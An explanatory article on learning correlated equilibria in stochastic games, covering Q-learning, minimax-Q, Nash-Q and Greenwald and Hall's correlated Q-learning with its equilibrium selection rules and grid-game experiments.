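# Learning correlated equilibria in stochastic games: Q-value updates and the choice among equilibria

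## Stochastic games, correlated equilibrium and Q-learning up to 2001

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries to maximize the numerical rewards it receives over time. Because an agent's rewards depend on what the others do, the field draws on game theory as well as machine learning. Correlated Q-learning, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published in 2003, is one of a family of algorithms that combine the two. The agents learn the value of each combination of actions in each situation, treat these values as the payoffs of a game for that situation, and solve the game to estimate the value of the situation itself. The solution is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, and agents that choose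 different ones can produce an outcome that belongs to none of them.

The ideas needed to learn correlated equilibria in stochastic games all existed by 2001. Stochastic games, a model of repeated interaction, date from 1953; correlated equilibrium dates from 1974 and Q-learning from 1989. From 1994 onwards, several algorithms put a game solver inside the Q-learning update.

### Stochastic games and discounting

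A stochastic game, or Markov game, has a set of players, a set of states and a set of actions for each player. At every step the players see the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determine each player's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. The model reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard setting of reinforcement learning, when there is only one player, and to a one-shot matrix game when there is only one state.

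Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 for two players with opposed interests, and Fink and Takahashi extended them to any number of players and any payoffs in 1964, as Rawat (2026) recounts in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Littman (1994) brought them to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalled that he had wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a video game called sumo, and pointed out that stochastic games are older than the MDP, which dates from 1957.

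Each player maximises its expected discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10. Some authors multiply all rewards by 1 − γ, which makes this total 1. This scales every value by the same factor, so the equilibria do not change.

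A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. In a stochastic game, "optimal" is less clearly defined, because how well a policy does depends on the other players. A good policy may also have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always makes the same choice loses to anyone who notices.

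### Correlated equilibrium

The usual solution of a matrix game is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a strategy, possibly random, and no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The players must randomise independently, a requirement that Robert Aumann dropped in 1974.

A traffic light shows the benefit of correlating players' actions. If two drivers approach a crossing and each tosses a private coin to decide whether to go, they will sometimes collide and sometimes both wait. The light instead draws one of two joint actions, (go, stop) or (stop, go), and shows each driver only that driver's own part. Each driver can infer the other's signal and, expecting the other to obey it, has an interest in stopping on red and going on green, so nobody has to enforce the signal. The light is a correlation device, or referee, and its distribution over joint actions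 is a correlated equilibrium (CE) because each player learns its own part of the draw, knows the probabilities behind it, and gains nothing by playing something else as long as the others obey.

The game of Chicken gives the idea numbers. Two vehicles are on a collision course, and each driver can stay on course (S) or leave it (L). With the payoffs that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) use in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, the game looks like this, player 1's payoff coming first in each cell:

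| | Player 2: L | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: S** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let p(LS) be the probability that the referee tells player 1 to leave and player 2 to stay, and likewise for the other cells. Suppose player 1 hears "L". The other player's part is then L or S in the proportion p(LL) to p(LS). Obeying earns 6p(LL) + 2p(LS), up to a common factor, and switching to S earns 7p(LL) + 0p(LS). So obedience pays if 2p(LS) ≥ p(LL). The same comparison for each player and each recommendation yields four rationality constraints:

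- Player 1, told L: 2p(LS) ≥ p(LL)
- Player 1, told S: p(SL) ≥ 2p(SS)
- Player 2, told L: 2p(SL) ≥ p(LL)
- Player 2, told S: p(LS) ≥ 2p(SS)

Any four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and satisfy these inequalities are a CE. One example is p(LL) = 1/2, p(LS) = p(SL) = 1/4 and p(SS) = 0. Both "told L" constraints hold with equality, and the other two are strict. Each player's expected payoff is 6 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 7 × 1/4 = 5.25.

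No CE of Chicken gives the players an expected total payoff above 10.5. Adding the two "told L" constraints gives p(LL) ≤ p(LS) + p(SL), so p(LL) is at most 1/2. The total payoff is 12 in LL, 9 in LS and SL, and 0 in SS (the crash), so the expected total is 9 + 3p(LL) − 9p(SS), which is at most 10.5.

All three Nash equilibria give the drivers a lower total payoff than the CE, which reaches 10.5. In the two deterministic ones, one driver stays and the other leaves, with payoffs (7, 2) and (2, 7). In the third, each driver independently stays with probability 1/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. The drivers then crash with probability 1/9, whereas the referee can avoid the crash altogether. A public coin that chose among the three Nash equilibria could not raise the total above 28/3. The CE does better because the advice is private, so a driver told to leave does not know whether the other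 was told the same.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a CE, one in which the players' parts happen to be independent. The CEs of a game moreover form a convex set, since the constraints are linear: any weighted mixture of two CEs is again a CE. A game with more than one CE therefore has infinitely many. Battle of the Sexes, the standard example of the resulting quarrel, has two players who want to end up at the same place but disagree about which:

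| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria. In a third, each player chooses its own favourite with probability 2/3. The players then choose the same action with probability 4/9 and expect 2/3 each, less than the 1 either would get at the other's preferred equilibrium. A referee who tosses a fair coin between (A, A) and (B, B) gives each player 1.5 on average. Picking (A, A) with any other probability w, and (B, B) otherwise, is also a CE. It is worth 1 + w to player 1 and 2 − w to player 2, so their interests in the choice of w are exactly opposed. If player 1 acts on the equilibrium (A, A) while player 2 acts on (B, B), the joint action is (A, B) and both get nothing. This mis-coordination can happen without either player making a mistake.

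The coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which goes back to Moulin and Vial in 1978, is a weaker notion. A distribution is a CCE if no player can expect to do better by committing to a fixed action before hearing its recommendation than by following the referee. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the referee draws each of the three ties with probability 1/3. A player who commits to any fixed action in advance faces an opponent who is equally likely to play each action, and so expects 0, the same as from following the advice. The distribution is therefore a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has also heard "rock" and can win by playing paper. With only two actions per player the notions coincide, because committing to S changes the play only when the advice would have been L. Much of the decentralised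 work after 2021 aims at CCE.

### From Q-learning to a game at every state

Learning enters with the single agent. In an MDP, let Q(s, a) be the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and let V(s), the value of the state, be the largest Q-value there. An agent who knew all rewards and transition probabilities could compute both by value iteration: guess V, work out Q from it, take the maxima as a new V, and repeat. Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 to do the same from experience alone. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent changes a single entry of its table:

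When an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to state s′, Q-learning applies the update Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γV(s′)), where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the Q-value towards its target. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 10, a reward of 1 and a next-state value of 20, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 and the Q-value moves to 10.9. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the environment generates next states according to those probabilities.

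Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers the learning rate at a suitable pace (the rates must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number). The proof uses the fact that if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most d, so the targets computed from them differ by at most γd. Errors therefore shrink by the factor γ with each round of updates, which makes the update a contraction. The successes and failures of the multi-agent versions depend mostly on whether their updates are also contractions.

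The simplest way to extend Q-learning to several agents is to have each one run it while treating the others as part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) gave two reasons against this in their critical survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. First, a table Q(s, aᵢ) over a player's own actions assumes their values don't depend on what the others do. In Chicken, however, staying on course is worth 7 or 0 depending on the other driver, so the learner ends up with an average over the others' past behavior, which drifts as they learn. Second, the maximum is the wrong way to value a state, because no player can choose the best cell of the game by itself.

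The first problem is easily fixed if each player keeps a table Qᵢ(s, a) over joint actions. The entries then no longer depend on the other players' current actions, although they still depend on everyone's later actions. The drawback is that the number of joint actions, and so the size of the table, grows exponentially with the number of players.

For a fixed state s, the joint-action values Q₁(s, ·), …, Qₙ(s, ·) are payoff tables for a one-shot matrix game among the players, called the stage game at s. Its payoffs include future rewards, so it can be quite different from the game of immediate rewards. Suppose the rewards in some state are those of Battle of the Sexes, (A, A) ends the game, and (B, B) leads to a state worth 10 to each player. With γ = 0.9, the entry for (B, B) becomes 1 + 9 = 10 for player 1 and 2 + 9 = 11 for player 2, against 2 and 1 for (A, A), so both players now prefer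 (B, B). As Littman put it, a player who has the Q-values can treat them as immediate payoffs in a series of otherwise unrelated matrix games and solve each one separately.

### What a correlated equilibrium of the whole game is

So far a CE is a property of a single matrix game. For a stochastic game, imagine a referee who follows a stationary policy π: in each state s it draws a joint action with probabilities π(a | s) and tells each player its part, step after step. If everyone obeys, the values satisfy

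Vᵢ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Qᵢ(s, a), summed over joint actions a,

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′), summed over next states s′.

The policy π is a stationary CE if, in every state s, π(· | s) is a CE of the stage game defined by the Q-values of π. Hakami and Dehghan (2014) state the condition this way in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, which studies games where players also face limits on their costs.

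The condition rules out only single departures, in which a player disobeys once and obeys ever after. A player might have a more elaborate plan, such as disobeying for a hundred steps to steer the game towards a state it likes. By the one-shot deviation principle, checking the single departures is enough. If all the others obey, player i faces an ordinary MDP, whose state consists of the state of the game and the advice the player has just received. (Hakami and Dehghan also include the others' previous actions.) Suppose some long plan gained an amount g over obedience. Because rewards are bounded and discounted, the player can cut the plan off after enough steps, obey from then on, and still keep more than half of g. The last departure in this shortened plan is followed by obedience, so it is a single departure and removing it loses nothing. Removing the earlier departures one by one, from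 last to first, also loses nothing, so the player would end up always obeying and still gaining more than obedience gives, which is impossible.

The argument relies on a referee who issues advice at every step, even after a player has disobeyed. Under other definitions, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, the referee hands out an entire policy once at the start or stops advising a player after its first deviation. These definitions give different sets of equilibria.

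Stationary CEs exist in every finite discounted game, because Fink (1964) proved that such games have a stationary Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a CE. Greenwald and Zinkevich (2005) gave a separate fixed-point argument in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Correlated Equilibrium Policies* because they wanted a proof that would suggest an algorithm, as the contraction proof for MDPs suggests value iteration. *Existence of stationary correlated equilibria with symmetric information for discounted stochastic games* (1992) proves that stationary CEs with public signals exist in games with general state spaces and compact action sets, under measurability and continuity conditions.

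These equilibria exist but can be hard to find, because the policy π must be an equilibrium of stage games whose payoffs depend on π. The constraints on π are linear when the Q-values are fixed, and the Q-values solve linear equations when π is fixed, but solving for both at once involves products of unknowns. An algorithm therefore has to alternate between the two, and it may not converge.

### One template, several value rules

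The algorithms of the 1990s all go back and forth in the same way. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described them as a matrix-game solver joined to temporal differencing, the technique of correcting an estimate by means of a later one. Shapley's method of 1953 already had this structure. It is value iteration with the maximum replaced by the value of a matrix game, and it requires full knowledge of rewards and transitions. The learning versions work from samples:

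1. In state s the players act. Each observes the joint action a, its reward rᵢ and the next state s′.
2. Each player computes a value Vᵢ(s′) from the stage game at s′.
3. Each player updates Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α (rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)).

Everything that distinguishes the algorithms is in step 2.

Littman's minimax-Q was the earliest. It applies to two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and it values a state at what a player can guarantee against the worst opponent:

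V₁(s) = max over mixed strategies p of (min over a₂ of Σ p(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)), the sum running over a₁.

Minimax-Q uses a linear program to find the player's mixed strategy p. A zero-sum game has a unique value even when its optimal strategies are not unique. The value is a non-expansion in the payoffs because the maximum and the minimum are, so the Q-value update remains a contraction. The Q-values therefore converge whatever policy the opponent follows, as long as the opponent keeps trying all its actions. However, a minimax-Q player keeps playing safe even against an opponent it could exploit.

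Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified soccer game, in which two players moved on a four-by-five grid and trained for a million steps. A minimax-Q player trained against another minimax-Q player won 53.7% of its games against a hand-built opponent. Ordinary Q-learning won 26.1% after training against a random player and 76.3% after training against another Q-learner. As a harder test, Littman froze each trained policy and trained a new challenger specifically to beat it. Both Q-learning policies then won no games, because they were deterministic and an opponent can block any deterministic attack in this game. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. A fully converged policy should have broken even, so a million steps were not enough for convergence even in this small game.

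The choice of value rule is less obvious outside zero-sum games. In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) proposed that a learner know in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. With a friend, it uses the largest entry in its own joint-action table, assuming the friend will help to reach it. With a foe, it uses the minimax rule on the same table. Both rules ignore the other player's payoffs, and both always converge. For teams with a common payoff, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier (1998) had instead used a learner that counts the others' past actions and values a state at the best it can do if those frequencies continue.

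Nash-Q, from Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, was the attempt at the general case. Each player keeps a Q-table for every player, computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at s′, and takes its own payoff there as the value:

Vᵢ(s′) = Nashᵢ(Q₁(s′, ·), …, Qₙ(s′, ·)).

To maintain the others' tables a player must observe the others' rewards as well as their actions, a requirement that makes this a coupled method. Suppose that the stage game at s′ is Chicken. The rules then pass back very different numbers to the previous state:

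| Value rule | What the learner uses | Player 1's value in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | The highest entry in its own table | 7 |
| Foe-Q (minimax-Q in zero-sum games) | The most it can guarantee against any opponent | 2 |
| Nash-Q | Its payoff at a Nash equilibrium | 7, 2 or 14/3 |

Two friend-Q learners would each expect 7, stay on course and crash. Two foe-Q learners would each expect 2, leave and receive 6. Neither estimate matches the payoff received. The problem with Nash-Q is that its row contains three numbers, and the definition of Nashᵢ does not specify which to use.

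### When Nash-Q converges

Hu and Wellman's 1998 paper came with a convergence proof, which rested on a lemma that the Nash update is a contraction. Michael Bowling published a counterexample to the lemma in 2000, in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, together with stronger assumptions under which it holds. The final version of the theorem, in Hu and Wellman (2003), *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, needs one of two conditions on top of the usual ones about exploration and learning rates:

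- every stage game that arises during learning has a global optimum, meaning a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff at once; or
- every such stage game has a saddle point, meaning a Nash equilibrium at which a player who stays put can only gain if the others deviate.

The players must also all use that equilibrium in their updates, every time.

The proof for the global optimum compares two Q-tables that differ by at most d, each with its own global optimum. Under the second table, player i gets at least as much from the second table's optimum as from the first's. So player i's value under the first table exceeds its value under the second by at most the difference between the two tables at the first optimum, which is at most d. The same argument with the tables swapped gives the bound in the other direction. The Nash value therefore changes by at most d, as the maximum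 does in ordinary Q-learning.

Without the conditions, the bound fails badly. For example, a solver for Battle of the Sexes might return the deterministic equilibrium with the larger total payoff. If player 1's payoff at (A, A) is 2.01 instead of 2, the solver returns (A, A), which is worth 2.01 to player 1. If that payoff stays at 2 and player 2's payoff at (B, B) is 2.01 instead, the solver returns (B, B), which is worth 1 to player 1. The two games differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, but player 1's value differs by 1.01. Noise in the estimates can therefore switch the solution back and forth, and each switch affects the Q-values of every state that leads to this one.

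Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, which are among the simplest mixed-motive games, satisfy neither condition. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to name natural games that satisfy either one, other than zero-sum and common-payoff games, for which simpler algorithms already worked. The conditions must also hold for every intermediate Q-table during learning, and nobody can check that in advance.

The conditions in Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem for Nash-Q are sufficient but may not be necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two small grid games whose stage games violated both conditions. It converged consistently in the game with a single equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed in the other, which had three. Rawat gives the success rates as 100% for the first game and between 68% and 90% for the second. Two small games are limited evidence, but the results fit the theory,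 since the failures occurred where the learners had several equilibria to choose from.

The players also cannot postpone the choice of equilibrium until learning is over, because the equilibrium chosen at one state fixes that state's value, which enters the stage games of all the states before it. Bowling and Veloso observed that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, suppose a game consists of ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, where each round is a separate state and the next round follows whatever the players do. Each round has two deterministic equilibria, so the whole game has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

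### Why a correlated equilibrium is easier to compute

A learner that follows Nash-Q solves a game at every update, so the time each solution takes matters. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. A CE is the solution of a linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The variables are the probabilities of the joint actions, and the constraints are inequalities like those written out above for Chicken. For n players with k actions each, there are kⁿ variables and about nk² rationality constraints, or nk for a CCE. Solving the program therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the Q-tables, but the tables grow exponentially with the number of players. This advantage over Nash equilibrium does not extend to stationary equilibria of whole stochastic games, which are PPAD-hard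 to compute even in the coarse correlated form.

CEs are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but the set of them is larger. In Chicken, player 1's value is 2, 14/3 or 7 in a Nash equilibrium, but it can be any number from 2 to 7 in a CE, because a referee can mix the two deterministic equilibria in any proportion. A linear program needs an objective to single out one solution. Albrecht and colleagues maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, while noting that other objectives would do as well. In Chicken, that objective selects the distribution worth 5.25 to each player. In Battle of the Sexes, it doesn't select a single equilibrium, because every mixture of (A, A) and (B, B) has the same total of 3. Greenwald and Hall gave their algorithm four objectives, or selection rules.

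## Correlated Q-learning, 2003: an equilibrium computed at every state

Correlated Q-learning (CE-Q) differs from minimax-Q and Nash-Q only in its value rule, which sets each player's value for a state to that player's expected payoff in a correlated equilibrium of the stage game there. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald and Hall (2003) sought an algorithm that converges and whose players best-respond to one another. Nash-Q players best-respond to one another when the algorithm converges, but often it doesn't. Friend-or-foe Q-learning always converges, but sometimes to a policy from which a player could gain by deviating. In a correlated equilibrium, following the recommended action is a best response if the other players follow theirs, so the open question was whether the values would converge.

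### One update, step by step

Each player keeps a Q-table for every player, including itself. A learning step in state s goes as follows.

1. The players take a joint action a, which may be an exploratory one.
2. Each player observes everybody's rewards r₁, …, rₙ and the next state s′.
3. Each player solves the linear program for a CE π of the stage game at s′, with the objective that the selection rule supplies.
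4. The solution gives every player i the value Vᵢ(s′) = Σ π(a′) Qᵢ(s′, a′).
5. Each player updates all n entries for the joint action just played: Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α((1 − γ) rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)).
6. The learning rate α falls a little, and play continues from s′.

Step 5 uses rewards scaled by 1 − γ. Player 1 needs the other players' tables to write down the program, because player 2's rationality constraints, for example, contain player 2's payoffs. On a board where two players have four moves each, the program has 16 variables and 24 rationality constraints (per player, four possible recommendations with three alternatives to each). The algorithm solves such a program at every step.

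When the objective is the players' total payoff, the program for Chicken returns the CE with p(LL) = 1/2 and p(LS) = p(SL) = 1/4, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5.25. Greenwald (2005) solved this program in slides for a talk, *Multiagent Learning in Games*, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports the same maximum.

Now suppose that Chicken is the stage game at s′. Both players' old entries for the joint action just played are 4, both rewards were 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor 0.9. Each player's new entry is

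0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5.25) = 3.6 + 0.4725 = 4.0725.

A rule that instead selects the equilibrium in which player 1 stays on course and player 2 leaves gives values of 7 and 2. Player 1's entry becomes 3.6 + 0.63 = 4.23 and player 2's becomes 3.6 + 0.18 = 3.78. The difference between the two rules grows if the same step keeps recurring. Both entries approach 4.725 under the first rule, while under the second they approach 6.3 and 1.8. The choice of equilibrium at the next state therefore changes the stage game at the earlier state, and can change its equilibria.

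Correlated Q-learning can be seen as ordinary Q-learning with one change. A single agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a player in a CE also acts greedily, but it first averages its Q-values over what the others are likely to do given its own advice. In the Chicken solution, a driver told to leave infers a 2/3 probability that the other was also told to leave. Leaving is then worth (2 × 6 + 2)/3 = 14/3 and staying is worth (2 × 7 + 0)/3 = 14/3, so obeying ties for the best choice. A driver told to stay knows that the other is leaving, so staying is worth 7 and leaving is worth 6.

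### Four ways to choose the equilibrium

Greenwald and Hall ran CE-Q with four selection rules, which the table applies to the same update.

| Rule | What it maximises over the CEs of the stage game | Values in Chicken | Entries after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the players' values | 5.25 and 5.25 | 4.0725 and 4.0725 |
| Egalitarian | The smallest of the players' values | 5.25 and 5.25 | 4.0725 and 4.0725 |
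| Republican | The largest of the players' values | 7 and 2, or 2 and 7 | 4.23 and 3.78, or the reverse |
| Libertarian | Each player's own value, separately for each player | Each player picks its own 7 | 4.23 and 4.23, if each player records the value of its own pick |

Under the libertarian rule, each player finds the CE that is best for itself and plays its own part of it. The resulting joint policy may not be an equilibrium. In Chicken, both drivers stay on course and crash, as two friend-Q learners would. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, later called the republican rule "plutocratic" and also used a "dictatorial" rule, in which all players follow the equilibrium that is best for one designated player. The dictatorial rule keeps the players coordinated, but it requires deciding in advance whom to favour.

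All four rules can be computed by linear programming. The sum of the players' values is already linear in the probabilities. For the egalitarian rule, one adds a variable z, requires every player's value to be at least z, and maximises z. For the republican rule, one solves a program per player, each maximising that player's value, and keeps the best result. *Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem* applies the four rules to a contest in which two players compete for job candidates, and uses two programs for each of the egalitarian and republican rules. For the egalitarian rule, one program maximises player 1's value among the equilibria where player 1 gets no more than player 2, and the other does the same with the players swapped.

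None of this guarantees a unique answer. A linear program has one best value for its objective, but many distributions may attain it. The utilitarian rule fixes the total, the egalitarian rule the minimum and the republican rule the maximum, and each can leave open which policy the players follow and who gets what:

- The utilitarian rule cannot choose among the mixtures of (A, A) and (B, B) in Battle of the Sexes, so it leaves the split between the players open.
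- The egalitarian rule settles Battle of the Sexes at 1.5 each. But change the payoffs so that (A, A) pays 1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, while (B, B) pays 1 to each and the other cells pay nothing. Player 1 can never get more than 1, so the best minimum is 1, and every mixture of the two equilibria achieves it. Player 2's value can be anything from 1 to 5.
- In Chicken, the highest value any player can reach is 7, and the republican rule doesn't say which driver should have it.

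The choice of equilibrium is even more ambiguous in the staff selection game. Three equilibria, which the paper labels C, D and E, tie for the highest total, so all three and every mixture of them are utilitarian. Player 1 prefers C and player 2 prefers D, and both equilibria are republican.

Such a tie requires an exact coincidence among the payoffs, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs will almost never have one. Symmetric games do have such ties, and researchers often use them as tests. Near-ties also cause trouble because a tiny error in the Q-values can switch the solution from one equilibrium to the other, as happened with Nash-Q in Battle of the Sexes.

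Even the objective can jump when a payoff changes slightly. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. A defector facing a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching to defection, and the utilitarian rule selects it. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 3.01, defection becomes strictly better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is then the only CE, and each player's value falls from 3 to 1. The CE update is therefore not a contraction in general, whichever selection rule one adopts, and the convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't carry over.

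### Shared tables and a central mechanism

Greenwald and Hall's experiments assumed that the players share their Q-tables and that a central mechanism chooses the joint action. With one set of tables and one solver, the players cannot follow different solutions of the same program, except under the libertarian rule, which lets each player choose its own. The experiments therefore test whether the values settle and what kind of policy results, but not whether separate learners could find and play the same equilibrium, which is a harder problem.

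Hakami and Dehghan separate two versions of the algorithm for this reason. In what they call semi-distributed CE-Q, every agent observes the others' rewards, keeps a model of their Q-tables and solves the program itself. In centralised CE-Q, one party solves the program for all of them. They conclude that CE-Q needs centralised play except in very special cases such as zero-sum games.

Shoham and colleagues, writing in May 2003 about a 2002 version of the work, were sceptical of the whole approach. They saw CE-Q as "throwing in the towel" on coordination because it assumes a correlating device from the outset. They could accept that assumption, but they objected to choosing one computed equilibrium out of many. A CE may be easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but that gives no reason to think the players will have access to the particular random signal it requires. They added that CE-Q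 seemed to end up at ordinary, uncorrelated Nash equilibria in the simulations reported by then, and that no formal convergence results existed.

The objection is fair for a group of independent agents. A single designer who runs all the agents can easily supply the signal with a shared random number, but could also ignore the players' incentives and just maximise the total reward. The observation about uncorrelated equilibria doesn't hold for the 2003 results, because one of the grid games produced a policy that uses correlation.

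### Three grid games

Greenwald and Hall tested CE-Q on three board games. Two players start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three board and simultaneously move one cell up, down, left or right. The game ends when anyone reaches a goal, and if both arrive on the same move, both score. When both try to enter the same cell and it isn't a shared goal, neither moves and each loses 1 point in games 1 and 2, or 50 points in game 3.

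In grid game 1, each player's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start, four moves away, with a reward of 100. The players only have to avoid bumping into each other. In grid game 2, they share one goal in the middle of the top row, with the same reward. Each can reach it in three moves, either through the middle column or up its own side, but a barrier above each starting cell makes moving up from there fail half the time. Both games come from Hu and Wellman's work on Nash-Q.

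Grid game 3 has the shared goal without the barriers, and its first move carries a bonus. If both players go up the sides, each gets 20 points. A player who chooses the middle gets 25, so two players who choose it together collide and net 25 − 50 = −25 each. Adding the 100 for the goal gives a version of Chicken:

| | Player 2: middle | Player 2: side |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: middle** | −25 each, and start again | 125, 100 |
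| **Player 1: side** | 100, 125 | 120, 120 |

After training, Greenwald and Hall had each pair of policies play its game repeatedly for 10⁴ moves and averaged the scores per game. The ordinary Q-learners in the comparison kept Q-values only for their own actions. Where the two players' scores differ, the higher one is listed first.

| Algorithm | Grid game 1 | Grid game 2 | Grid game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
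| Q-learning | 100, 100 | 100, about 50 | 125, 100 |
| Foe-Q | 0, 0 | about 67 each | 120, 120 |
| Friend-Q | collides to the limit | collides to the limit | collides to the limit |
| Utilitarian CE-Q | 100, 100 | 100, about 50 | 116, 116 |
| Egalitarian CE-Q | 100, 100 | 100, about 50 | 117, 117 |
| Republican CE-Q | 100, 100 | 100, about 50 | 125, 100 |
| Libertarian CE-Q | 100, 100 | 100, about 50 | collides to the limit |

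Friend-Q failed in every game because each player assumed that the other would make way. Both headed for the same cell, bounced back and tried again until the moves ran out. In games 1 and 2, each player lost one point per collision, for a total of 10⁴ points. The foe-Q players instead assumed that the other was hostile. In game 1, a hostile opponent could always keep a player from its goal, so neither player had a reason to try, and neither ever scored.

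In game 2, both foe-Q players tried to cross the barrier, where an opponent cannot block them. On each attempt, both get through with probability 1/4, exactly one does with probability 1/2, and otherwise they try again. Each player is therefore among the first through with probability 2/3, which explains their score of 67. All the CE-Q variants had higher total scores because one player took the middle route and was certain to earn 100, while the other tried its barrier and reached the goal in time on about half of its attempts.

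### Why grid game 2 has only one equilibrium in the end

Grid game 2 looks like Battle of the Sexes, since each player wants the middle for itself but would rather try the barrier than collide. Correlated Q-learning learned the same kind of policy under all four selection rules, although one would expect the rules to lead to different policies in such a game. The value of starting again after a collision explains this result.

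Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' values at the starting position, with γ = 0.9. (The factor 1 − γ is left out for legibility.) A player who reaches the goal on the third move gets 100 discounted twice, or 81. A player at the barrier while the other takes the middle gets half of that, 40.5. If both try their barriers and both fail, which happens a quarter of the time, they are back at the start. The stage game is:

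| | Player 2: middle | Player 2: barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: middle** | −1 + 0.9V₁, −1 + 0.9V₂ | 81, 40.5 |
| **Player 1: barrier** | 40.5, 81 | 40.5 + 0.225V₁, 40.5 + 0.225V₂ |

After a collision, each player loses a point and a move, but the game continues. If the game ended instead, the top left cell would be worth −1 to each player, and there would be two deterministic equilibria, one favouring each player. Suppose the current estimates favour player 1, with V₁ = 81 and V₂ = 40.5. If player 2 chooses the middle, player 1 gets −1 + 72.9 = 71.9 by colliding and 40.5 by taking the barrier. If player 2 takes the barrier, player 1 gets 81 from the middle and about 59 from the barrier. The middle is therefore better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out, and chooses the barrier, worth 40.5, over colliding, worth −1 + 36.45 = 35.45.

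Such a game is called dominance-solvable, meaning that removing actions that are worse in every case leaves a single outcome. A CE never recommends a strictly dominated action, so that outcome is also the only CE, and the utilitarian, egalitarian, republican and libertarian rules all select it. The outcome is worth 81 and 40.5, the same values that made it the only one.

There are still several solutions, though. The mirror image, with V₁ = 40.5 and V₂ = 81, is self-consistent in the same way. There is also a symmetric solution, in which both players randomise, going for the middle about 88% of the time, and expect about 41.6 each. That makes three sets of Q-values, which fits the three equilibrium Q-functions that Hu and Wellman reported for their second grid game. Going for the middle becomes a player's dominant action once that player's estimate of the starting position's value exceeds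 about 46. This threshold is low, so the choice between the two lopsided solutions happens early in training, possibly by the luck of a few samples. Once the values have settled, only one equilibrium is left for any selection rule to choose.

### Correlation and collision in grid game 3

The selection rules led to different outcomes in grid game 3. The republican rule gave one player the middle, and the players scored 125 and 100. Under libertarian CE-Q, each player chose the equilibrium that gave it the middle, so both moved there and collided repeatedly until they reached the move limit.

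Under the utilitarian rule, each player averaged 116. If they had only taken turns going through the middle, each would have averaged 112.5. When both go up the sides, the average for that game is 7.5 points higher, so they must have done this a little under half the time, with one of them going through the middle in the remaining games. They did this without colliding, whereas two players who randomised independently, each sometimes choosing the middle, would sometimes have chosen it together. The policy is therefore a correlated equilibrium that relies on private recommendations to coordinate the players, and not just a Nash equilibrium that the solver happened to return.

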